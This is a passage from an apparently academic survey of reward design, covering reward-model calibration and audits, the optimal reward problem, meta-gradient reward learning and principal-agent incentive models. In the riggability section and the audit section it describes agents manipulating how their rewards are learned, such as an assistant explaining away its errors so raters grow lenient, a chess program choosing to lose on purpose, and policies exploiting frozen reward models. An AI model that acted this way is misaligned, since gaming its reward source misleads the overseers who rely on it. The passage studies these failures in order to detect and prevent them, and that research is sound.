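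New labels can also test the formula itself. If A scores 1 above B, and B scores 1 above C, then A scores 2 above C, and 88% of judges should prefer A to C. Suppose the new labels match the first two gaps, but only 60% of judges prefer A to C. No set of scores fits all three results, so the assumed model of the judges is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well.

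A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured this for reward models on RewardBench 2. Each model scored four responses to a prompt, and an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula turned the scores into a probability that each response was the best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, and the correlation was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise constraints. The benchmark fixes in advance which response is best, so the test measures whether a model's confidence is justified, not how well it predicts a split among judges.

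Thies and colleagues also explain how a forecast can be right on average but wrong in every case it covers. A reward model might predict that 60% of judges will prefer the careful answer, whether the question is about medicine or holidays. If the true figures are 80% for medical questions and 40% for holiday questions, and the two kinds are equally common, a check on the pooled data won't reveal the errors. Developers therefore have to check the predictions separately for different groups of questions and judges.

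An outcome-trained reward makes no predictions of this kind. The designer set a gap of 4 between careful and breezy answers to make one policy careful, so the judges' 60–40 split is not evidence against that gap. The designer can still test whether this reward, used in this training procedure, produces a policy that does well on u. That test requires a training run, and its result applies to the reward as a whole, so someone who objects to a particular score has nothing to check it against.

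### Using a reward again

A good record of preferences should remain useful when the policy changes. Leike and colleagues say one advantage of reward modeling is that developers can swap in a more capable agent. But a reward tuned to the results of one policy may contain corrections specific to that policy's behavior.

Suppose the designer wants answers of about 100 words, and the assistant's answer lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 150 words and a standard deviation of 20. If the designer can adjust only a penalty per word, the best penalty with β = 1 is 0.125, which lowers the average to 100. If the next model already averages 100 words with the same spread, the old penalty would lower its average to 50. A reward fitted to judges who prefer 100-word answers would peak at 100 and leave the new model's average unchanged, although it might have moved the old model's average only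 part of the way to 100.

The setting can change too. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that can reach three states, where the user prefers A to B and B to C. The learned reward correctly ranks A first but ranks C above B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there, so a designer who looks only at results will not notice the error. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. An assistant could fail in the same way when a new rule forbids its usual answer and it has to choose another. Labels comparing B with C would have exposed the mistake before anyone relied on the agent.

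Gleave and colleagues therefore compare reward functions directly, without training a policy. Their measure, EPIC, removes differences due to potential-based shaping and then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a broad sample of transitions. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. They prove that a small distance limits how much the best policy for one reward can lose under the other, even if the environment behaves differently, provided that the sample covers the transitions these policies make. *STARC* (2023) later proved that no distance of this type is sound, meaning that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns the environment allows. EPIC also needs the true reward, or a good substitute, for comparison. The reuse argument shows what an accurate record would make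 possible, but only experiments can show whether real label-fitted rewards transfer better.

### When the learner can steer its own goal

The argument so far assumes that people's judgments stay the same whatever the policy does. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while pursuing it. Its main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. A banker's career brings a reward of 10, and a doctor's brings 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor".

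Now suppose that asking the mother subtracts 1 point from the reward. A child who maximizes the final reward still asks her to get the easier goal, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. But whichever career is right, asking her makes the outcome 1 point worse.

Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. A learning process assigns a probability to each reward function R after each complete history h of actions and observations. The expected reward function is then

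e(h) = Σ P(R | h) · R

The process is unriggable if every policy gives the same average of e(h) over the histories it produces. In the example, asking the mother leads to the banker's reward and asking the father leads to the doctor's, so the process is riggable.

A stronger requirement is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the correct reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable because the child's question only reveals which career is right.

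A process can be unriggable and still open to manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays White or Black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Swapping doesn't change the one-half chance that White's victory becomes the goal, so the process is unriggable. But the program will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

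Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid world. In one case, both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent learned to ask neither. Without an answer, its reward remained an even mixture of the two goals, so it collected the banker's money for a nominal return of 4.9. Its return under the correct reward, the doctor's, was −0.1.

Label fitting avoids this problem if people judge a fixed set of responses before policy training begins. It no longer does when developers collect labels on the policy's own responses during training. Leike and colleagues recommend collecting labels this way because policies learn to exploit frozen reward models. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

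An outcome-trained reward doesn't have this fault if u is fixed in advance. The training reward depends on how policies behave, but in the outer problem the designer judges it by u, regardless of how much reward the policy collects. A designer who knows that the child should become a doctor gains nothing by offering 10 points for banking, since the resulting policy would do badly on u. The exception would be a policy that collects reward over many rounds of outer training and can anticipate the designer's adjustments. If the designer keeps raising the bonus for careful answers until the assistant is careful, such a policy might earn more in total by being careless at first. A policy trained only to maximize the current reward has no incentive to do this.

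The problem returns if u is learned from people's reactions to the policy's responses. Suppose the raters can apply either a strict standard, under which the assistant scores at most 0.4, or a lenient one, under which it can score up to 0.9. If the assistant explains its errors away, the raters become lenient, but the explanations lower its score by 0.1 under either standard. The assistant can then score 0.8 with the explanations and only 0.4 without them, so the designer's own search, in the outer problem, makes the same choice as the child and selects a training reward that encourages the explanations.

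A reward fitted to those raters' labels could be manipulated in the same way. Riggability is therefore a reason to keep the source of the judgments fixed, and it counts against both label fitting and outcome training when the policy can affect that source. A policy can also shape its own labels without a deliberate strategy. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) found that even reward models with no bias of their own can amplify a policy's bias when its biased responses are also its better ones.

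Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy, in which the agent pursues the reward people would have chosen if nobody had switched the agent on. A rough equivalent for an assistant would be to learn u from raters who have seen only responses from an older, fixed model.

### Faults that can be measured

The main objection to label fitting is that human labels are a poor record of what people want. Judges make mistakes, see only a sample of responses, and don't show their reasons when they pick one. The scores also depend on an assumed model of how judges choose, and that model may be wrong even about what the judges are comparing. The best reply is that a label-fitted reward is supposed to match something outside itself, so researchers can measure many of its faults and sometimes repair them.

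*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) addresses the problem that people's choices don't include their reasons. A student who chose Brown University over Penn State probably liked its small classes and didn't care that it comes first in the alphabet, but the standard formula treats both differences as equally plausible reasons. The paper's method has a language model name a few factors likely to matter, such as privacy in moral dilemmas or emotional depth in films. After each choice, participants saw in plain words what the preference model would infer and could confirm, remove or change it. In two experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 choosing films, these edits improved predictions of choices the model had not seen.

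Missing labels are another problem, especially when developers infer preferences from what users do instead of asking them. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that reward models should accurately reflect user preference because errors can misguide the policy's training. They study signals such as copying an answer. Suppose 80% of users like the assistant's factual answers and 80% like its casual conversation. If half of the satisfied users copy the factual answers but only 5% copy the conversation, the copying rates are 40% and 4%, and a reward model fitted to them would badly underrate conversation.

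The method separately estimates how likely users are to like a response and how likely they are to act on it. The corrected loss is unbiased if these estimates are right, but that is hard to achieve because usage logs don't record which users liked an answer without copying it. In tests with simulated copying, where the true preferences were known, the method produced accurate reward models and improved the policies trained on them.

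Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured what reward models learn from two datasets of human preferences. They trained the same model on 25 random subsets of each dataset. Each comparison appeared in 20 of the subsets, so they could measure how including it changed the model's prediction. The reward models mostly memorized easy comparisons, in which one response was clearly better. In the dataset with responses from 21 different language models, they also learned to favor the style of particular language models. On unseen pairs, they relied too much on simple cues such as length and compliance with the request. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that such reward models cannot yet judge quality where it depends on context.

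Auditors can also examine a finished reward model without new labels. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) call reward models the "most direct and explicit encoding of human values in AI systems". They used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever (about 128,000 or 256,000 answers, depending on the model). Models trained for similar purposes ranked the answers very differently. They also found that the models gave systematically low scores to references to groups such as Jews, Black people and gay people, perhaps as a side effect of training against harmful answers. When they examined the word probabilities of fine-tuned language models instead, common words such as "The" and "A" made the results harder to interpret.

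A follow-up by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced some of the differences to the language models underlying the reward models. Reward models built on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love", relatively high, while those built on Meta's Llama favored words about achievement, such as "success". The difference remained when both kinds were trained on identical preference data. Part of a label-fitted score therefore comes from the underlying model rather than the judges, which makes the score a less reliable record of their preferences. But because the score is meant to record those preferences, researchers can clearly recognize this influence as a fault. That is harder with an outcome-trained reward, where a high score for "success" could be either a bias or a correction for a policy that produces "love"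 too often.

Audits can also lead to repairs. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations for a reward model's scores and filters them with counterfactual tests. From 50 pairs of responses, it identified six likely biases in one model, including a preference for redundant elaboration and prestigious language. Fine-tuning on data built from such findings improved three reward models on two bias benchmarks and largely preserved their general ability.

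New labels cannot expose an error that all the judges share, such as a preference for confident mistakes. Audits cover only the responses someone thinks to test, while a policy in training searches much more widely. Hero was one of the Atari games in which the learned reward tracked the true score well. But when researchers froze a learned reward for Hero and trained a new agent on it, the agent's learned reward kept rising while its true score collapsed. To find such errors, an auditor has to train a policy. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) does this by training one policy to search a frozen reward model for exploits and a second model to detect them.

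## The case for choosing rewards by the behavior they produce

If some of a reward's errors can be found only by training a policy on it, a designer can use the results of training to choose the reward. Many designers already do this by hand. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports correspondence with the teams behind eight papers on self-driving cars. All eight had written a reward as a weighted sum of features, trained a policy on it, and changed the weights or the features until they were satisfied with the policy. The final weights therefore reflected how the learning algorithm responded to them as well as what the teams thought good driving was.

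### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) formally defined this kind of choice in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, starting from evolution. Natural selection favors animals that reproduce, but animals also find eating, playing and exploring rewarding. On this view, evolution has selected rewards that lead a learning animal to behave in ways that help it reproduce.

The general form of the problem comes from Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. It takes an agent A with a fixed learning algorithm, a set R of candidate rewards, a distribution P of environments, and a designer's objective u, which they call fitness. The objective scores the whole history h of an agent's life, so time lost while learning counts against a reward. The optimal reward is

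r* = the r in R that maximizes U(r), where U(r) = E[u(h)]

The average covers environments drawn from P and the histories that A produces in them while learning from r.

If R contains u itself, written as a reward, then r* can never do worse than u, because r* has the highest value of U of any reward in R.

This guarantee covers only the average over P, for this agent. Suppose half of an assistant's questions are about cooking and half about medicine, and training on u gives a score of 0.6 on both. Adding a bonus for short answers raises the cooking score to 0.9 and lowers the medical score to 0.4. The average rises to 0.65, so the designer chooses the reward with the bonus. A hospital that adopted this assistant would have done better with one trained on u. The guarantee also assumes that the designer finds the true maximum. With only a few noisy training runs per candidate, the one that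 scores highest may have done so by chance.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when a reward that worked in its training scenarios is used in new ones, such as those with a type of terrain the designer never considered. The paper proposes that the agent treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpret it in light of the environment it was designed for, and act cautiously elsewhere. Interpreting the reward's scores therefore requires knowing the training environments.

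### A reward for opening boxes

Singh and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated 6 × 6 grid, divided by walls into four rooms. Two of the four corners each have a box. A closed box contains food, but the agent must eat on the step right after opening the box, while it is half-open, or the food escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step. Only eating counts toward u, at one point per meal.

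The agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the discounted future reward of every action in every state. It updates these estimates with experience and usually takes the action with the highest one. The experiment compared 54,000 candidate rewards that depended only on hunger and the state of the boxes, and averaged results over 200 sampled environments. In the constant condition, food was available throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the step condition, the lifetime was 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half.

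| State of the agent and boxes | Best eating-only reward, constant condition | Best reward, constant condition | Best reward, step condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | −0.005 | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | −0.005 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
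| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.005 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In both conditions, agents trained on the best overall reward ate more than agents trained on the best reward that depended only on whether the agent had just eaten or was hungry. In the step condition, the reward for half-open boxes got the agent to practice finding and opening boxes before there was any food. The best overall reward also led the agent to run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both, while the agent rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box for it to close.

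The designer values every meal equally and doesn't care about boxes. But someone who read the constant-condition reward as a record of the designer's preferences would conclude that the designer likes opened boxes, at about a third of the value of a meal, and that a meal is worth more than twice as much when both boxes are open. In the step condition, where only the food supply is different, a half-open box scores just 0.04 more than the other hungry states, so the same reader might think the designer had changed their mind about boxes.

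The size of such a bonus matters. Under some of the other candidate rewards, agents kept both boxes open even more often but neglected to eat. In the 2009 paper, Singh and colleagues found that size also mattered for an agent that could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Every reward that beat the best eating-only reward penalized thirst, but the penalty worked well only within a narrow range around 0.04.

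These experiments show that a useful reward can differ greatly from u. They provide little evidence about new environments, because the boxes have only six possible layouts and the search covered all of them. Singh and colleagues also chose the chance of a box closing so that running between the boxes would be an effective strategy.

The best reward can rank outcomes in the opposite order from the designer. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) describes an agent that can eat worms, worth 0.04 points each to the designer, or use them as bait to catch fish, worth 1 point each. Fishing takes about 12,000 steps to learn. With a lifetime between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit, so the best reward strongly favors eating worms and penalizes eating fish. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favors fish and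 penalizes worms. An agent trained on the designer's own values needs a lifetime of about 40,000 steps to do well by fishing.

The switch also depends on how often the agent acts at random. More random actions make it harder to carry a worm to the fish without eating it, so the best reward continues to favor worms at longer lifetimes. Because of the switch, reusing a short-lived agent's reward would teach a long-lived agent to avoid what the designer values most.

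### Policy Gradient for Reward Design

Trying tens of thousands of rewards is practical only in very small worlds. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), which improves the reward during a single agent's lifetime. The agent has a model of its world and plans ahead before each action. Its training reward has parameters φ, and the algorithm repeats four steps:

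1. The agent looks d steps ahead in its model and gives each action a score Q(a), the discounted training reward it can expect after taking that action.
2. It picks an action with probability π(a) proportional to exp(τQ(a)), where τ controls how strongly it favors high scores. The designer's objective then gives the step a value u.
3. The algorithm calculates how a change in each reward parameter would have changed the log probability of the chosen action. It adds the result to a fading record of earlier ones: z ← κz + ∂log π(a)/∂φ, with κ between 0 and 1.
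4. It updates the reward: φ ← φ + αuz, where α is the step size.

Suppose an agent that doesn't look ahead is equally likely to go left or right, with τ = 1 and an empty record. It goes right and finds food, so u = 1. The derivative is 0.5 with respect to the reward for going right and −0.5 with respect to the reward for going left. With α = 0.1, the reward for going right rises by 0.05 and the reward for going left falls by the same amount. If the agent instead looks one step ahead with a discount factor of 0.95, the reward it expected for its next action also made going right more attractive, so that reward rises by 0.0475.

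The third step requires the derivative of a plan, which is obtained by following the same branches as the planning itself:

∂Q_d(a)/∂φ = ∂r(a)/∂φ + γ · E[∂Q_{d−1}(a′)/∂φ]

Here a′ is the action the agent would plan to take next, and the average is over the next situations its model predicts. Since the agent replans at every step, a change in the reward affects its behavior immediately. PGRD therefore doesn't need to finish an inner training run or invert a Hessian. It provably converges, typically to a local optimum.

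Sorg and colleagues tested this approach in a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. The designer wants the agent to eat as many worms per step as possible. The agent can see the worm and learns an accurate model of the grid.

At planning depth 6, changing the reward brought no gain because the worm is never more than six steps away, so the agent can already plan all the way to it using the designer's reward. At every smaller depth, agents that changed their reward eventually ate more than agents that kept the designer's. Agents with a separate reward value for each combination of observation and action, a form that can produce any policy, approached the best possible result at every depth. Agents with a more compact reward, based on how recently they had visited each place, learned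 faster at depths 3 to 5 but fell short at depths below 3.

In another test, the agents had a map that wrongly left out the walls between the corridors. PGRD still found rewards that led to the best possible result, but learning took more than ten times as long. Deeper planning made it slower still, and the agent that ignored the map learned fastest. The reward had to compensate for the map's errors, so if someone corrected the map, the agent would probably have to learn a new reward.

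PGRD also helped when the agent couldn't see the worm until reaching it. In that setting, agents that planned with the designer's reward did worse than agents that didn't plan, because their model predicted worms in places they had just checked. Agents that changed their reward improved at every planning depth, though only slightly at depth 0.

### Are the agent's limits the reason?

Sorg argues that a different reward is useful because agents are bounded. Consider the best agent that a designer can build with limited computing power and the best agent possible without any limits. Their expected scores on u have this order:

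limited agent trained on u ≤ limited agent trained on r* ≤ unlimited agent trained on u

The unlimited agent does as well on u as any agent could, so no other reward can improve its performance. A different reward can help only a limited agent, by narrowing the gap between its performance on u and the unlimited agent's.

The thesis measured this gap in a version of the worm world in which moves never fail. The thesis counts planning steps differently from the PGRD paper, so a depth of 8 is enough to reach every worm. The best reward brought no gain at depth 8 or above, or at depth 0, where the agent acts at random whatever the reward. The gain was greatest in between, where the best reward sometimes helped as much as looking two steps further ahead. A better reward therefore helps only when the agent is limited but still capable enough to respond to it.

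Potential-based shaping also falls short here because it preserves the set of optimal policies, and a bounded agent may need a reward with a different optimal policy. Singh and colleagues tested an agent that couldn't see the worm from a distance and didn't remember where it had already looked. When rewarded only for eating, it got stuck and averaged 1.09 worms in 10,000 steps, while random movement yielded 60.5. The best reward put most of its weight on actions the agent hadn't taken recently and less on eating, and it yielded 408.7.

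Sorg compared the same kind of agent, which didn't keep track of where the worm could still be, with one that did. With the best reward, the first agent ate 0.0745 worms per step, while the agent with the better memory ate 0.1153. A good reward therefore made up for much of the missing memory, but fixing the memory would have helped more. Whether a designer should change the reward or the agent depends on which is easier to change.

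A different reward can also be useful when the agent maximizes something other than what the designer counts. Suppose a perfect planner with a discount factor of 0.99 can have 1 point now or 2 points in 100 steps. It values the later reward at 0.73, so it takes the point now. A designer who adds up points without discounting would prefer the 2 points, and can get the agent to wait by setting the later reward to 3, which the agent values at 1.10.

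The KL penalty creates a similar mismatch, which is why changing the reward raised U in the example with wrong, passable and excellent answers. Another cause is that u may not be available as a training reward, since a reward that depends only on the current step cannot express every task. Sorg's comparison avoids this problem by allowing rewards to depend on the whole history.

All of these could be called limits, since Sorg counts an agent as unbounded only if it does as well on u as possible, but the claim is then true almost by definition. It is more informative to say that a different reward can help whenever training on u would not maximize u. The distinction matters for assistants because a more capable model may need less help with planning, while a fixed KL penalty would still pull it toward its reference policy.

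Singh and colleagues cite a related argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, based on people's lack of knowledge. If people fully understood how the world works, they would leave the most descendants by caring only about how many they left. Since they don't, it helps if they also want food and sex. An assistant that doesn't know which habits lead to correct answers might likewise benefit from a reward for checking its work, even if the designer cares only about whether the answer is correct.

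### When the search has to pay for itself

All these comparisons ignore the computing time spent finding the reward. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, point out that a designer could spend that time on deeper planning instead. They call it weak mitigation if a better reward than the designer's own exists, and strong mitigation if searching for it is a better use of limited computing power than planning with the designer's own reward. They tested this with nested agents, in which one part searches for a good reward while the other plans with the current one.

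In a small foraging world, nested agents did better when they had less than about 0.22 milliseconds of computing time per decision. With more time, planning further ahead with the designer's reward worked better, and it was optimal at depth 11. In a larger world with a correct model, the threshold was about 8 milliseconds. When the agents had to learn the model, nested agents did better at every budget tested, partly because their rewards encouraged exploration. In a simulated taxi task, however, a nested agent that had done well when given a model performed poorly when it had to learn one.

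The largest test used the board game Othello, which has about 10²⁸ possible positions. Each agent played 12 series of 30,000 games against a fixed opponent. The reward gave a learned weight to a piece on each square, while the designer counted only wins and draws. The nested agent could take nearly twice as long per move as a conventional agent with the same planning settings, but it still won more often when the conventional agent was given equal time. Part of this advantage may come from adapting to this particular opponent over the 30,000 games, which the conventional agent could not do because it had no reward to adjust between games.

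Bratman and colleagues note that an extensive search can be worthwhile if designers use the resulting reward for a long time. But the reward has to keep working as the agent and its environment change, and the original guarantee doesn't cover those changes.

### From planning agents to learning agents

PGRD works for agents that make a new plan before each action, whereas an assistant's policy changes through many small training updates. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) extended the idea to agents trained this way in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*. An intrinsic reward supplements or replaces the reward that defines the task. Their algorithm learns one and adds it to the task reward, and they tested it on Atari games and simulated robots.

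The basic calculation, called a meta-gradient, applies the chain rule behind the hypergradient to a policy update instead of a finished training run. The reward parameters φ change in the direction that would have made the updated policy better on u. Differentiating through only one or a few updates takes much less compute than differentiating through a whole training run, but it can miss effects that appear later.

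*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) addresses this by learning the reward over whole lifetimes. Each simulated agent starts with a new task and a random policy and trains on the learned reward. A separate value function estimates how much task reward the agent will earn over the rest of its lifetime, so the learned reward can encourage early exploration that increases task reward much later. *How Should an Agent Practice?* (2019) considers periods when no task reward is available, much like the first half of the step condition in the boxes experiment. In *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024), the search for an intrinsic reward can use detailed task rewards, but the agents tested with the resulting reward receive only sparse ones. The search could therefore be worthwhile when detailed feedback is impractical to provide every time.

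A designer may also have hints about how to solve a task, and some of them may be wrong. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, combine the task reward r_p with a hint r_aux:

r(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) · r_p(s, a) + φ₃(s) · r_aux(s, a)

The outer problem adjusts φ so that the trained policy earns as much task reward as possible, and setting φ₃ to zero removes the influence of a bad hint. The method, BARFI, also favors rewards that work with a small discount factor, because such rewards quickly show whether an action was good. It uses the implicit formula for the hypergradient but approximates the inverse Hessian without storing the matrix, so the resources it needs grow only in proportion to the number of parameters.

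They tested it on balancing a pole, with scores up to 500, and on driving an underpowered car up a hill, with scores up to 1. In the pole task, the hint rewarded actions that matched either a good policy or a bad one. In the car task, it rewarded either an effective strategy or simply high speed.

| Method | Pole, good hint | Pole, bad hint | Car, good hint | Car, speed hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
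| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Hint added to task reward | 498.9 | 9.04 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Hint used as a potential | 8.98 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI did slightly worse than simply adding a good hint to the pole task, but it was the only method that did well in all four cases. The potential-based results seem reversed because the hints depended on actions, which the original theorem doesn't allow. If an agent follows the hint twice in a row and the hint is worth 1 each time, the shaping bonus is γ − 1, or −0.01 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. Following a good hint can therefore reduce the agent's reward, and a bad hint discourages the bad actions.

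Gupta and colleagues also found reasons to change the reward that are unrelated to misleading hints. The most common policy-gradient update leaves out a discount term and is not the exact gradient of any objective. They prove that a sufficiently flexible reward and discount factor can correct this error without changing the learning algorithm. Because such a reward compensates for an error in the algorithm, it would no longer be right if a developer switched to an exact update.

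### Current searches and new environments

Many current searches have a language model write the rewards, as *Eureka* did. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), *Eureka*'s rewards matched those of human experts in 83% of 29 simulated environments. Later systems differ mostly in how they choose what to try next. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) compares several of them with limits of 72 or 128 candidate rewards per task. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), a search modeled on *Eureka* uses GPT-6 Astra to write only four candidates over two rounds. Each candidate still requires training a new policy from scratch, in 4,096 parallel simulations for 2,250 rounds of updates. A better language model may reduce the number of attempts needed, but not the computation each one takes.

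There is less evidence for language-model assistants. When Zeng and colleagues trained a small model to write happy tweets, standard RLHF did substantially worse than their nested method. They attribute this to standard RLHF not accounting for how the reward model and the policy affect each other. But the outer objective in that experiment was to predict preferences, so the result supports accounting for the policy when training a reward model, not choosing a reward for the quality of the policy's answers.

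Some rewards chosen by their results also work in environments that played no part in the search. Sorg placed an agent in a world with a dark room where it couldn't tell two locations apart. With the designer's own reward, the agent kept going in and out of the room and ate 0.0138 worms per step. The best reward penalized it for visiting places where its model made bad predictions, which raised the figure to 0.0895. In a different world, where a fan blew the agent off course, the same reward produced 0.0782, compared with 0.0806 for the best reward found for that world and 0.0335 for the designer's own. The reward probably carried over because it addressed the agent's tendency, in both worlds, to misjudge what would happen in certain places.

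*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports that a reward found by search failed when the environment changed. The agents had simulated needs, and the training reward depended on how much their actions reduced those needs. The search adjusted twelve parameters, including how much each need counted and how quickly it returned, to find a reward that helped agents learn the designer's task. The experimenters then added a new free action that reset an agent's needs and retrained an agent on the selected reward. Its learning collapsed, and it did worse than an agent trained on the task reward alone.

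## Rewards as incentives, and why the best incentive can differ from what the designer values

Economists studied a version of the outer problem long before reward models existed. An employer wants good work but can set only the terms of pay, and the employee then decides what to do. Game theorists call the employer the leader, who moves first, and the employee the follower, who responds. Economists also call them the principal and the agent. In training an assistant, the designer is the leader, the training reward is the pay, and the trained policy is the follower's response.

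Pay schemes can fail much as training rewards do. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, recounts that Sears paid the mechanics in its auto-repair shops according to the profits from repairs that customers authorized. The mechanics misled customers into authorizing unnecessary repairs, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. The economic question is which pay scheme works best once the employer takes into account how workers will respond to it.

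### A model with two tasks

Suppose an agent divides its effort e = (e₁, e₂) between two tasks. The work is worth f·e = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ to the designer, and the effort lowers the agent's payoff by |e|²/2 = (e₁² + e₂²)/2. The designer can pay only for measured performance, not for the value itself. Measured performance equals g·e plus random noise with variance σ². The agent receives a fixed salary plus b for each unit of measured performance.

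An agent who dislikes risk values an uncertain income at less than its average. In the standard model the deduction is ρb²σ²/2, where ρ is the agent's risk aversion. Leaving out the salary, the agent therefore maximizes

b(g·e) − |e|²/2 − ρb²σ²/2

The derivative with respect to e is bg − e, so the agent chooses e = bg. Its choice depends on how effort affects the measure, not on how effort affects what the designer values.

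The salary only divides the gains between the two sides, so both can do best with the b that maximizes the total surplus:

S = f·e − |e|²/2 − ρb²σ²/2 = b(f·g) − b²(|g|² + ρσ²)/2

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b = f·g / (|g|² + ρσ²)

Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, derive this formula for any number of tasks.

Suppose the designer values both tasks equally, f = (1, 1), but the measure counts the first task twice, g = (2, 1), and there is no noise. The best b is then 0.6, and the agent's effort is (1.2, 0.6). This work is worth 1.8 and costs 0.9, leaving a surplus of 0.9. The best possible effort is (1, 1), with a surplus of 1, but no b can produce it because b changes only the amount of effort, not how the agent divides it. If the designer paid the full 1 for each measured unit, effort would rise to (2, 1) and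 the surplus would fall to 0.5.

Without noise, the formula becomes b = (|f|/|g|) · cos θ, where θ is the angle between f and g. Gibbons separates the effects of scale and alignment. The ratio |f|/|g| corrects for scale, so if the measure were (20, 10), the best b would be 0.06 and nothing else would change. The cosine reflects alignment, which is how closely the measure's relative weights match the designer's. The best b yields a fraction cos²θ of the maximum possible surplus, or 90% in this case. With g = (1, −1), the measure is useless and the best b is zero.

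A measure is valuable if paying for it leads to valuable actions, and a high correlation with value doesn't guarantee that. Gibbons credits the economist George Baker with using this model to correct a common misunderstanding of this point. A company's earnings and its stock price may rise and fall together because the business cycle affects both, yet a manager rewarded for earnings may neglect long-term investment. In the model, if the same random noise affects both the measure and the value, the two are perfectly correlated as long as effort stays fixed, even with g = (1, −1).

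Noise can lower the best payment even when the measure is perfectly aligned. If f = g = (1, 1) and ρσ² = 2, then b = 2/4 = 0.5, half the true value of the work. Paying the full value would get the agent to make the ideal effort but expose the agent to so much risk that the surplus would be zero. There is some doubt about how much this matters in practice. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) points out that the standard test is whether incentive pay is lower in more uncertain environments, and that the evidence for this is weak.

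The agent can also make mistakes. Suppose the designer can measure each task exactly and set a separate payment for each, but the agent believes that the second task costs twice as much as it does. With payments w₁ and w₂, the agent chooses e₁ = w₁ and e₂ = w₂/2. To get the ideal effort of (1, 1), the designer has to pay (1, 2), although both tasks are worth the same. If someone later corrected the agent's mistake without changing the payments, its effort would become (1, 2) and the surplus would fall from 1 to 0.5.

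| Situation, with f = (1, 1) | Surplus if each measured unit pays 1 | Best payment | Surplus with best payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact measure, no noise, no mistakes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Measure counts the first task twice | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Exact measure with noise, ρσ² = 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent doubles the cost of the second task | 0.875 | (1, 2) | 1 |

The designer's values are the same in every row, so the best payments differ only because of differences in the agent and the measure. There is no distortion in the first row, where the designer can pay for exactly what is valuable and nothing limits the agent's response. This case is the economic counterpart of the unlimited agent in Sorg's comparison.

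### When part of the job can't be measured

In the model so far, working harder on one task doesn't make the other more difficult. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) allows tasks to compete for the agent's attention. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests didn't measure. The critics thought a fixed salary would be better than rewarding only the measurable part of the job.

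Suppose test preparation and creative thinking are each worth 1 per unit of a teacher's effort, but only test preparation can be measured, and the measure has no noise. The teacher does some of both without incentives. If each extra unit of effort on test preparation takes half a unit away from creative thinking, the best payment for test preparation is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If each extra unit instead adds half a unit of creative thinking, the best payment is 1.5. If it takes away 1.2 units, the best payment is −0.2, so the designer should penalize test preparation even though it is valuable and measured accurately.

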